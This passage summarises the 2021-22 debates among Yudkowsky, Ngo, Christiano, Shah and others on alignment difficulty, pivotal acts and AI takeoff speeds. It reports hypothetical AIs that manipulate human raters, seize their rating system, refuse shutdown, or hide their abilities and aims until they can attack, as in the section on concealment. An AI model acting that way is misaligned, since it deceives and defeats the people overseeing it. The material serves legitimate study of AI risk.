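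Soares thought much of the dispute came down to this contrast between shallow and deep cognition. He expected systems like GPT-3 and AlphaZero, which he thought relied on shallow patterns, to be too weak to save or destroy the world. He expected the danger to come after a shift to AIs whose plans hold together like a laser beam. He guessed that Ngo hoped to save the world without such AIs and saw the recent progress as a reason to think it possible. If years pass between the two stages, researchers can practise alignment on systems that are useful but not yet lethal. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world. But on 14 September he also said that a longer period was consistent with his model, so this pessimistic forecast didn't follow from his theory of planning. According to MIRI, he and Ngo returned to the contrast between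 shallow and deep cognition on 4 October.

#### Limits on what the AI does

Another way to make an AI safer is to limit the tasks it is given. In an essay of 25 September, as summarised by MIRI, Ngo expected narrow AI to surpass humans in many types of scientific research. He was optimistic about rewarding agents for doing well on bounded tasks. This would probably involve human feedback and some version of iterated amplification, Christiano's idea that people supervise an AI with help from other AIs.

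Ngo had explained the intuition to Yudkowsky on 5 September. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days may become superb at them but still lose track of what it is doing when it runs for a month, because it never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky had limits like this on his own list of sensible precautions, but he didn't trust them to hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold jump and said he would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one.

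Ngo also thought developers could use a great deal of data to reward AIs for following instructions. He guessed that obedience might then constrain an AI about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Evolution selected only for fitness, yet humans want food and sex, and they invented contraception. Ngo objected that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them pursue it directly. Yudkowsky answered that strong optimisation produces things that correlate with the target in training but can stop correlating with it later. Ngo's objection matters more now, since a model trained on much of the internet does have a concept of obedience.

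Ngo's last design was an AI that writes plans for people to read and never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to write. If it picks plans that people approve of, it is searching for ways to get approval. If it picks plans that work, the plans contain the powerful steering that worried him. Ngo suggested training it to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating its readers. Yudkowsky replied that a nanotechnology designer that spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

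Shah later gave a better defence of this design. If people read a plan before acting on it, a harmful plan has to be complicated enough to fool them, so the AI must be more capable before it can cause extinction. This only helps if the AI can do something decisive before it can deceive its readers. Shah thought there was a fair chance that it could, and Yudkowsky thought there was almost none.

### Coordination between states

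A pivotal act is only necessary if nothing else will stop the race. Ngo suggested using AI to monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. He also suggested that AI could help produce evidence of the danger that would frighten world leaders into holding back. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring at the level required was politically impossible and that AI contributed little to it. He also thought persuading leaders would take superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

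On 14 September Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about governments in more detail. Yudkowsky thought that governments could at best cooperate as well as the United States and the Soviet Union had to avoid nuclear war, and he doubted that they could still manage even that. He thought the most likely outcome was that governments would prepare for AGI about as well as they had for the mortgage crisis of 2007. He also cited the American regulators who stopped hospitals from running their own Covid tests early in the pandemic.

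Ngo replied that the pandemic also showed governments making enormous sacrifices to reduce a risk, since many had imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity. He said Yudkowsky was picking the gloomy interpretations, but added that he was not predicting governments would respond to AI the same way. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns. He thought a world where only two parties could ever build AGI would be vastly safer, but would still have less than an even chance of survival.

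In November, Ngo said the whole debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Most of that shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how difficult coordination would be. He found Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence not too implausible, but not strong enough to support his conclusion.

### Why alignment might not keep up with capability

Shah joined the debate in November and accepted more of the argument than Ngo had. In the Shah and Yudkowsky log, he agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that developers will eventually build AIs that do it, but he wanted to know why that reasoning would be aimed at a bad goal.

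Their working example was a much larger version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by building its own model of them. Developers train it on video games, text, images and robot tasks, then on answering emails and tweets, with users rating its replies. At this stage it is too weak to fool anyone, so people can judge its work fairly well. Later it becomes able to design nanomachines, a task unlike anything it was rated on. Yudkowsky expected its skill, but not its corrigibility, to carry over to the new task. Shah saw no great reason to expect either success or failure.

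One argument Soares gave for the asymmetry was that patterns of thought useful in many areas are present in every problem the AI faces, and training rewards them constantly. He said the values its developers intend are not part of those problems, have no simple definition and get much less direct reinforcement. Shah replied that internet text implicitly contains a lot of human values, and that training on human feedback is not so far removed from those values.

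The November conversation stopped before Yudkowsky had fully explained why the AI's goals would be wrong. He returned to the question on 21 February 2022 and gave two kinds of reason. One is that training an AI for a goal doesn't necessarily make it want that goal. It may have other aims that happened to produce the right behaviour in training, just as natural selection produced people who build Moon rockets without much thought for how many genes they pass on. When such an AI becomes more powerful and meets new situations, it can still plan well, but pursuing its aims no longer serves the training goal.

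The other reason is that the feedback itself is wrong, because human raters make systematic mistakes and can be fooled. An AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that it could get them by manipulating the raters or taking control of the rating system. On this argument, even perfect training on human feedback is fatal once the AI is strong enough.

Shah had partly answered both points in November. He argued that an advanced AI would already understand the concepts people use, so it wouldn't be shocking if training connected those concepts to its goals in the right way. He said he wouldn't predict this of GPT-3, which didn't understand them well enough. He also said other AIs could help mistaken raters. In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which was better, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's errors. Yudkowsky's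 main objection was that this wouldn't get far enough to matter, because he expected some successor to MuZero to end the world before models trained purely on text could design nanomachines.

Shah also brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the AI starts out unsure what people value and treats their behaviour as evidence. While unsure, it has reason to ask questions and be careful about anything irreversible. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to set its starting assumptions so that it ends up with the right values. If those assumptions are wrong, he said, the AI will learn all it can from people and then stop deferring to them. Shah agreed that such an agent would not let people shut it down. Soares added that corrigibility is meant to help people survive their own mistakes, but this design works only if they haven't made a serious one.

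Shah came away puzzled by the other side's confidence. For most steps, he could agree that guaranteeing safety would require a solution, but not that humanity was nearly certain to die without one.

### What each would count as evidence

Yudkowsky hoped that Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, could teach a model to recognise nonviolent text and then test it on very unusual text, which might show researchers what the model had actually learned in place of nonviolence. Shah already had about five contrived examples of models learning the wrong thing in this way. He expected trouble from models as weak as GPT-3, so one more failure would not have changed his views much. He would have learned more from a model that understood the concept and still failed to act on it.

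Yudkowsky and Shah also couldn't agree on a bet. Yudkowsky compared his opponents to people planning their first startup, who become pessimistic only after it fails. Shah took this as a testable claim and offered to bet on whether researchers would grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed. Yudkowsky said the failure he had in mind would kill everyone, so Shah dropped the offer.

Shah then separated two meanings of "the first try". He accepted the first, that a failure of alignment is fatal the first time anyone builds a superintelligence they can't control. He mostly rejected the second, that work on weaker AIs teaches almost nothing about that moment, and he thought that believing it would explain much of Yudkowsky's confidence. Weaker AIs might mislead researchers because they lack general intelligence, or because they are behaving well until they can get away with misbehaving. A fast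 takeoff might also leave little time to study the safe AIs most similar to the dangerous one.

Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The researchers who met at Dartmouth in the 1950s hoped to make major progress on AI in a summer, and they learned that the problem was harder than that, but not how to build AGI the next year. This example suggests only that one failed attempt rarely reveals the solution. AI researchers had decades of further attempts after Dartmouth, and the participants in the debate disagreed about how many attempts alignment researchers would get.

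### The 2022 restatements

Both sides soon set out their positions in essays. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky said that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He compared the situation to the early decades of neural networks, when most networks used a component called the sigmoid. The field took decades to discover and adopt the ReLU, which is simpler and works better. He expected people to face the "first critical try" at alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids. His standard for success was low. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* explains that he counted an AI as aligned if it didn't cause an existential catastrophe.

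Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI might well permanently disempower humanity and that a catastrophic failure would allow no second attempt. Like Shah, he denied that this made earlier experiments uninformative. The two essays isolate four cruxes:

| Crux | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much weaker AIs can teach | Too little, because methods that work on them will fail at the dangerous level | A great deal, through ordinary trial and error |
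| Whether survival needs a pivotal act | It does | Aligned AIs can reduce the danger in many smaller ways, including by demonstrating it |
| Which ability comes first | An AI that can do decisive alignment work is already dangerous | AI will greatly speed up research before it can easily overpower humanity |
| Whether people can check an AI's alignment research | They mostly can't | They often can, since checking is usually much easier than inventing |

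Much depends on whether lessons from weaker AIs carry over to powerful ones. If they do, researchers can correct their methods as they go, and a series of modest improvements might be enough. Otherwise, the same improvements could leave people confident in methods that are about to fail.

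## September 2021: whether AI's effects would grow smoothly before AGI

Researchers can learn from weaker AIs only if those AIs exist for long enough, and do enough, for people to study them. Christiano had argued in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" that they would. At Ngo's request, Yudkowsky went through the essay on Discord on 14 September 2021, quoting one passage at a time and objecting to nearly all of them. Christiano joined him that evening, and they argued until after midnight. The log by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains both the commentary and the argument.

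### Measuring takeoff by world output

Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. People could check this definition against economic statistics. He expected similar steps along the way, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly seven times today's rate, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

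AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for those lasting months or years. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts also searched economic history for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found precedents between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, a period for which estimates of output are very rough.

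Whether a takeoff passes the test depends on how fast AI's output is growing when it begins to rival human output. An example in the LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing 1/81 as much as people, so the total rose from about 1 to 2 times human output over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes the increase more than a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

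If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by about a quarter over the previous four years, so this takeoff would be fast, although the curve is smooth in both cases.

Yudkowsky thought the test described someone else's view. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky himself expected growth to stay at about 5% until everybody fell over dead within three seconds, and never to reach 3,000%. If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

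Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. People who expected a slow takeoff usually expected that impact at a later date than Yudkowsky did. It would come sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes possible, and the two sides disagreed about that date.

### The argument from slightly worse AIs

Christiano's core argument is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The world will therefore already be changing radically when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

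One reason to expect somebody to build and use the slightly worse AI is that investors could profit from it. Christiano argued that if a company could raise enough money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that only transformed the world. The owner would get six months of absurd profits. A government seeking a military advantage would have a similar reason to act early.

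Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would, in some sense, exist first, but he didn't think this implied much. He argued that an earlier system could have 19 of the 20 critical insights without having 95% of the later system's intelligence, or even 10% of its impact. He asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also brought up AlphaGo, the first aeroplane and the atomic bomb, which the group argued about at length later in the month. He thought that after any fast takeoff, people could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. He said people could already describe GPT-3 this way, but it wasn't transforming society.

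Christiano replied that his claim was about what a system can do, and that he had no strong view about systems with 90% of the technology. If an AI can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, he expected that an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have taken off first. He agreed that individual projects often leap forward when somebody finds a missing trick, but he didn't expect this at the state of the art, where people have already used the easy tricks.

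This reply makes the argument harder to refute with examples like Amazon, since a company with most of Bezos's ideas might not be able to do most of what Amazon does. It also means Christiano needs a reason to expect a long series of systems with nearly the same abilities, which he thought competition would produce.

### Chimps and humans

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's favourite evidence that a small difference in design can have enormous effects. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of humans' impact on the environment. According to Astral Codex Ten, chimps have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimps, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

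Christiano had tried to answer this in the essay. He argued that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps, which depends very little on doing science, designing technology or building up a culture. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for them. AI developers, however, will be trying to make their systems useful, and if a simple change makes a product ten times better, they will want to make it early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it finally opens one, sales shoot up overnight, but a company that cares about profit would have had one all along.

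Christiano also argued that the chimp example can't shift anyone's beliefs very far. Suppose that, before considering chimps, someone gave his explanation a 25% chance of being right. Then a sudden jump in human abilities was at least 25% likely even if intelligence improves as smoothly as other technologies. Seeing the jump can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is special by at most four. Yudkowsky answered that theories devised to explain away the few awkward facts available often don't deserve much prior probability.

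He thought chimps were useless because they aren't general. To build a nuclear plant, a species has to master physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that its ancestors never encountered, and natural selection would never train an animal in each subject separately. Yet humans can build one with brains that evolved for making handaxes and competing with rivals. Natural selection can't have added many genes since humans and chimps diverged, so he concluded that some modest addition to a chimp-like design must bring a huge range of abilities at once. AI developers might come across something similar, whatever they are optimising for.

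Yudkowsky granted that developers who aim for generality should get a different curve from evolution's. GPT-3 and MuZero were already better than chimps at a wide variety of tasks, though he thought neither was as smart or as deeply general. A few weeks later, Ngo asked him whether GPT-3's shallow abilities were evidence for Christiano's view. In the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky called them "some evidence" for Dario Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's. But a different curve needn't be smooth, and he complained that Christiano had assumed smoothness without saying what the curve would look like or why.

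Shulman questioned whether human evolution involved a new kind of brain. In the log by Shulman and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that intelligence improves performance more in some occupations than in others. Its correlation with success at work may be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual labour. For an elephant or an orca, he suggested it might be 0.1 or 0.05. If so, selection for intelligence would have been much weaker in these animals, even though they already had big brains. In the later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Shulman said that better hardware and stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture could also explain human evolution, so it wasn't strong evidence of a fundamental innovation in the brain's "software".

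The existence of humans shows that blind search can find a very general design, but not whether developers will find many useful, less general designs on the way. Alexander tried mapping the 500 million years of animal evolution onto the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years between chimps and humans correspond to about one year. That would be a fast takeoff, since a chimp-level AI probably can't double the economy. But he called the comparison "very very unlikely and forced" and said Christiano had persuaded him not to put much weight on the chimp analogy.

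### Regulation

AI could improve steadily and still have little effect on GDP if the law stops people from using it. Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came afterwards, from bureaucracy, so cutting the design time to an hour would gain almost nothing. Perfect machine translation wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. He said that governments could double GDP if they wanted to by opening their borders and letting people build houses, and he expected them to be no more willing to let AIs build houses.

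Yudkowsky argued that regulation can delay useful AI products but wouldn't stop an AI that kills everyone. In his example, a company has technology good enough for a true self-driving car. Regulators would approve the car a few years later, but the same technology ends the world before then.

Christiano had argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that the delay in deploying AI would shrink gradually. Since current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, he reasoned, AIs in between should take an intermediate time. When Yudkowsky asked what an AI revolution would be allowed to improve, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He thought some places might refuse to build such things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. His scenario also didn't require most people to adopt AI. He estimated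 that Google made up about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers grew to 10–20%.

Yudkowsky was unmoved, because every developed country already rejects open borders and he thought their regulators were remarkably consistent in making the same mistakes. He believed the economy no longer rewarded small amounts of cleverness, only inventions clever enough to get around the bureaucracy, such as Bitcoin.

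Christiano had assumed that anyone who believed in a sudden AGI should also believe in sudden, hugely profitable AI products. Yudkowsky thought an AI might suddenly end the world, but he didn't particularly expect sudden, hugely profitable ones. By the end of the night, Christiano said that learning this was his main update from the conversation. It meant they couldn't use the most convenient measure of an AI's importance, which was how much people would pay for it.

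### Concealment

An AI might also hold back deliberately. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with goals its operators wouldn't approve of will do nothing suspicious while it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, because it doesn't want to get caught. Once it is very certain of concealing everything, it no longer has that reason to wait. The improvement from 95% to 100% may be small and may take only a couple of hours, but after it an AI that had looked harmless attacks. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, its best strategy is to hold back for a year, during which economic growth would be lower than its real abilities would allow.

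The developers may have reasons to keep quiet too. If their AI can design fairly good nanofactories, but not ones good enough to save the world, showing it off would only attract unwelcome attention.

Christiano didn't respond directly to the point about concealment that evening. He came closest when he claimed that earlier systems could do "practically the same thing" as the one that ends the world. Applied to deception, this would mean that less skilful deceivers come first, and some of them might misjudge their chances and get caught. Yudkowsky had already argued that people given an early warning would most likely see an AI avoiding some of the things they disapproved of and be pleased with it. If they did understand what was happening and stopped to fix it, he thought they would fail and somebody else would carry on. His argument therefore depends on how people respond to a bad sign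 as well as on how well the AI hides.

Regulation and concealment might keep smooth progress from showing up in the statistics Christiano wanted to use, but neither is a reason to think AI's underlying abilities will jump.

### When AI overtakes human researchers

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to eventually improve itself. Yudkowsky calls runaway self-improvement FOOM. Christiano replied in "Takeoff Speeds" that before any AI is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. In the chat, he tried to estimate a timescale for this.

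He guessed that people make AI systems twice as useful about once a year. He expected AI to gradually take on more of the research, so that at some point people and AIs together would make progress twice as fast as people had alone. He expected AI-driven research to overtake human research when the two were about equally fast, which would be when it could double AI's abilities in about a year. He saw no reason for this to happen only once the doubling took ten seconds. He thought human culture had likewise overtaken biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution.

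Yudkowsky kept asking what this meant in practice, and whether the whole field had to move twice as fast, including the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with all the real bottlenecks included. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls, or how much better the results get when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought this would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

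After the crossover, progress speeds itself up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, research then goes twice as fast, so the next takes 6 months and the one after that takes 3. Added up without end, the doublings take:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/2) = 2 years

| Months since the start | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1× |
| 12 | 2× |
| 18 | 4× |
| 21 | 8× |
| 22.5 | 16× |

The tenth doubling, which makes research about a thousand times as fast, comes 17 hours before the two years are up. The speed after *t* years is 2 ÷ (2 − *t*). This curve has no jumps, but it goes to infinity at two years, so some physical limit would have to interrupt it. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore also ends very fast.

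The result depends on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of research. If each doubling needed one and a half times as much research as the last, it would take three-quarters as long, and the total would be four years. If each needed twice as much, the extra speed would cancel out the extra difficulty, so every doubling would take a year and there would be no explosion.

Christiano also said he would expect a hard takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day began to. Years of unused progress could then take effect at once.

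### The reactor comparison

Yudkowsky thought the remark about mediocre self-improvement ignored how feedback loops work. In a nuclear reactor, the *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. He said there was a "very huge gap" in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, about 368,000 neutrons are left after 1,000 generations and 45 after 10,000. With a factor of 1.001, there are about 2.7 million after 1,000 generations and 22 billion after 10,000. Similarly, one AI might find a few ways to improve itself and then run out, while a slightly better one finds enough to keep improving indefinitely.

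Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. By rough analogy, he also expected AI to go from mediocre to great at improving itself in about a month, or possibly an hour.

The reactor shows that a smooth change in design can cross a sharp threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve after crossing one. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, each generation of neutrons is only 0.1% larger than the last, and the growth is fast because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI takes months, progress just above the threshold could be quite slow. Christiano's crossover model is an attempt to estimate that speed.

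Alexander wasn't sure there was a threshold to cross. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI keeps its improvements, so he thought any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. Human researchers were also keeping progress going in the meantime. He pictured the human labour needed per breakthrough shrinking steadily as AI gets better. It would fall to a thousandth of an hour before it reached zero, so the last step would make little difference. Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, probably already made AI research slightly easier. On Alexander's reading, Yudkowsky had to assume that after this small benefit there was a wide gap in which better AI brought no further benefit, followed by superintelligence. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a gap.

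Yudkowsky had a better objection. He noticed that Christiano seemed to mean five years, not five days, when he said mediocre AI comes "before" great AI. To pass the GDP test, an AI must be general enough to double the world economy over four years. The test also requires that nobody turn it into something far more dangerous during those years, even though success on that scale would tempt a developer to try again with a hundred times the compute. Christiano's own series lasts only two years, so at least half of any four-year doubling would have to come before AI had overtaken human researchers.

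*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes a later model in which Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very dangerous.

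### What each expected to see first

Christiano wanted forecasts on record. He complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would catch gradualists flat-footed without saying in advance what those events would be. In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, they made these forecasts:

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | "Crappy" ones, then slightly less crappy ones, with a large speed-up in coding well before the end | Various jumps in Codex's ability; neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would be very surprising |
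| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars, then trillions, invested in AI and its hardware | Trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" |
| World output | Very likely at least one year of 10% growth before AI can end the world | On trend until the world ends abruptly |

Christiano also expected AI to take years to go from the level of a poor human performer to that of the best on many tasks. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that this would happen quickly. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky agreed that he expected the time from human to superhuman level to get shorter, and joked that Christiano would claim this trend as his own.

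Christiano started the investment forecast from a guess that $10 billion a year was going to AI research and $100 billion to hardware research. He used "crazy" to describe a time when Google would be spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research, chipmakers would be expanding so fast that they bid up the prices of their supplies, and soaring valuations would let AI companies spend a noticeable share of world output. He thought AI revenues would probably be in the trillions by then. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

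He also made smaller predictions. He guessed that Codex's revenue would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. He expected Nvidia, which made most of the chips used for AI, to lose its tenfold markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He admitted he had been wrong about this over the previous year, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and the semiconductor shares he held instead rose 50%. In comments on the published log, he valued machine translation at about $100 million a year and expected it to grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year.

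Yudkowsky expected GDP to stay on trend because it is the sum of so many activities, each with its own bottlenecks, that a jump in one barely moves the total. He thought an AI that built its own nanotechnology wouldn't be held back by the rest of the economy because it wouldn't depend on it. He was less definite about the effects of less capable AI. If AGI hadn't arrived in ten years, he imagined there might be self-driving cars, a "super Codex" and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI-powered anime girlfriends. He said 10% growth caused by AI was compatible with his model, but he would take it as a sign that Christiano's story was coming true.

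The forecasts don't test the two views equally. Steady growth in AI revenue would fit both, though only Christiano had predicted it. Both men pointed out that the event that would most clearly prove Yudkowsky right would leave nobody alive to collect on the bet. Christiano thought it was fair for a theory to make no distinctive predictions until the end, but that its supporters then shouldn't claim credit for predicting well.

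### From technology to impact

The arguments about GDP rested on how smoothly better technology converts into better thinking, and better thinking into effects in the world. Christiano expected steady improvement in technology to produce steady improvement in its effects, at least where people are working hard to achieve it. Yudkowsky thought smooth conversions happen, but not usually "from technology->cognition->impact".

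Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how the same progress can look both smooth and sudden. Imagine that an AI's IQ triples every year but nobody can measure it directly. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Language models had already shown a mild form of this. Their error in predicting text fell along a fairly regular line, but the writer Gwern argued that nobody could have used the line to predict when the models would become useful. Yudkowsky asked what it meant to be a gradualist about abilities that have no known relation to the smooth trends. Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in AI's effects, such as the jobs it does and what people pay for them. If Yudkowsky cared about something else, Christiano said, he should name it.

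In Christiano's view, the smooth conversion depends on competition. If thousands of people are looking for improvements and investors are funding every promising route, nobody is likely to find a huge improvement that everyone else has missed. Yudkowsky called this a world without secrets, borrowing an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. In such a world, nobody can spend $1 billion on the key route to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, and could even imagine AGI arriving in the middle of the "gold rush". But he thought major inventions usually come from nearby areas where few people are investing.

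Shulman thought this required too much of a coincidence. He expected AI to accelerate wildly anyway, as it improved its own software and hardware. He said in the log by Christiano and colleagues that an unprecedented leap from a new algorithm at exactly the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle". Cotra said that, on Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk had already happened and, like the original, hadn't been a huge deal at first. Yudkowsky replied that AGI was "just a Thing That Happens". People could fit it into a grand story about technology afterwards, but he didn't think the story would help them predict it.

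In their log, Yudkowsky asked Christiano on 4 November whether his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research, and Christiano agreed that something like this was "load-bearing". He expected far more work to go into whatever led to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021. He also said it would seriously challenge his view if a big AI application came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working.

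## Late September 2021: what past technologies say about sudden jumps

Christiano thought that if a small group's insight could lead straight to a world-changing AI, something similar should have happened with other technologies. He asked Yudkowsky for an example other than nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky gave several, and between 20 September and 2 October the participants argued about whether these examples were really jumps and whether they were relevant to AI.

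### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo broke the trend in how well computers played Go, even though it contained very little that was new to AI. In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he called going from strong amateur to top professional in four years "a HELL of a leap".

Christiano answered that, according to a report written before AlphaGo, Go programs had been improving by about one *stone* a year since 1980. He used "stone", normally a unit of handicap, to mean a fixed difference in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier. One of those stones came from using more compute during play. The gain was close to the old trend, and Christiano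 estimated that this version was only one or two stones weaker than the best humans.

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned entirely by playing against itself (the log mostly calls it AlphaZero), was harder to fit to the trend. Christiano first put it about five years ahead of the nearest competition. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had searched for a unit that made the past look predictable, so Christiano recalculated the lead in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind placed AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates differences between very strong programs. His final estimate was still about ten years, and he admitted that he had also understated the gap up to the Lee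 Sedol match.

Christiano accepted that there had been a jump in Go and attributed it to increased spending. Individual programmers had been setting the state of the art until a large lab began working on the game. Shulman agreed that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go. He says in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that this analysis was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee, so it was not just an explanation invented afterwards. But a surge of spending could also produce a jump in AGI, unless developers are already spending heavily when the important ideas arrive, as Christiano expected.

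### AlphaFold 2, transformers and GPT-3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 shocked protein specialists in 2020 even though its predecessor had already surprised them. Yudkowsky attributed its success to DeepMind's unusual skill at combining many known techniques. In a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he guessed that about 20 deep-learning researchers had worked on it, compared with perhaps one to three less impressive researchers on earlier efforts. He wouldn't have been surprised if DeepMind had also used a thousand times as much compute. But he doubted the smaller teams could have come close to its results with that compute, because they wouldn't have thought of doing what DeepMind did.

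Christiano also expected that DeepMind's team had been large compared with its rivals, but he drew the opposite lesson, that a big team entering a small field can make giant improvements. Neither of them had checked the numbers. Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2 had fairly little monetary value, and said in the log with Yudkowsky that he was surprised only when research produced something worth much more than it cost. He still counted it as a data point against his view, though not a strong one.

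Christiano made a larger concession about the transformer, the neural network design used in GPT-3, which Google researchers published in 2017. He had said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever idea helped as much as using four times the compute. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have counted as such an idea. Christiano looked at the original paper and found gains of about 100-fold on English–German translation and 10-fold on English–French. He called this evidence against his view. He expected such gains to shrink as the field grew, and said that a world where small teams got hundredfold gains as transformative AI approached would be very far from the one he expected.

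GPT-3 fitted his view better. Before it came out, researchers had published *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size, data and compute. Cotra pointed out that these had predicted GPT-3's performance, and asked why Yudkowsky kept citing GPT-3 as support for his position. Yudkowsky granted the point but didn't think prediction error measured the change people had noticed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when many abilities seemed to start working at once. Christiano replied that developers had also spent about a hundred times more on GPT-3. Shulman said that people's ratings of how much sense a model made tracked its benchmark scores well.

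Yudkowsky also distrusted the way people describe a trend after it has broken. In 2000, processor clock speeds were rising every year, and many people thought this was Moore's law. Clock speeds then levelled off, but people could plot a different measure and say the law still held. He remembered home computers getting far faster between 1990 and 2000 and hardly any faster between 2010 and 2020. Shulman didn't expect any trend to last forever. Since the scaling laws had held over eight or nine powers of ten, he was confident they would hold for the next two powers of ten, but not for the next ten.

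### The vertical axis

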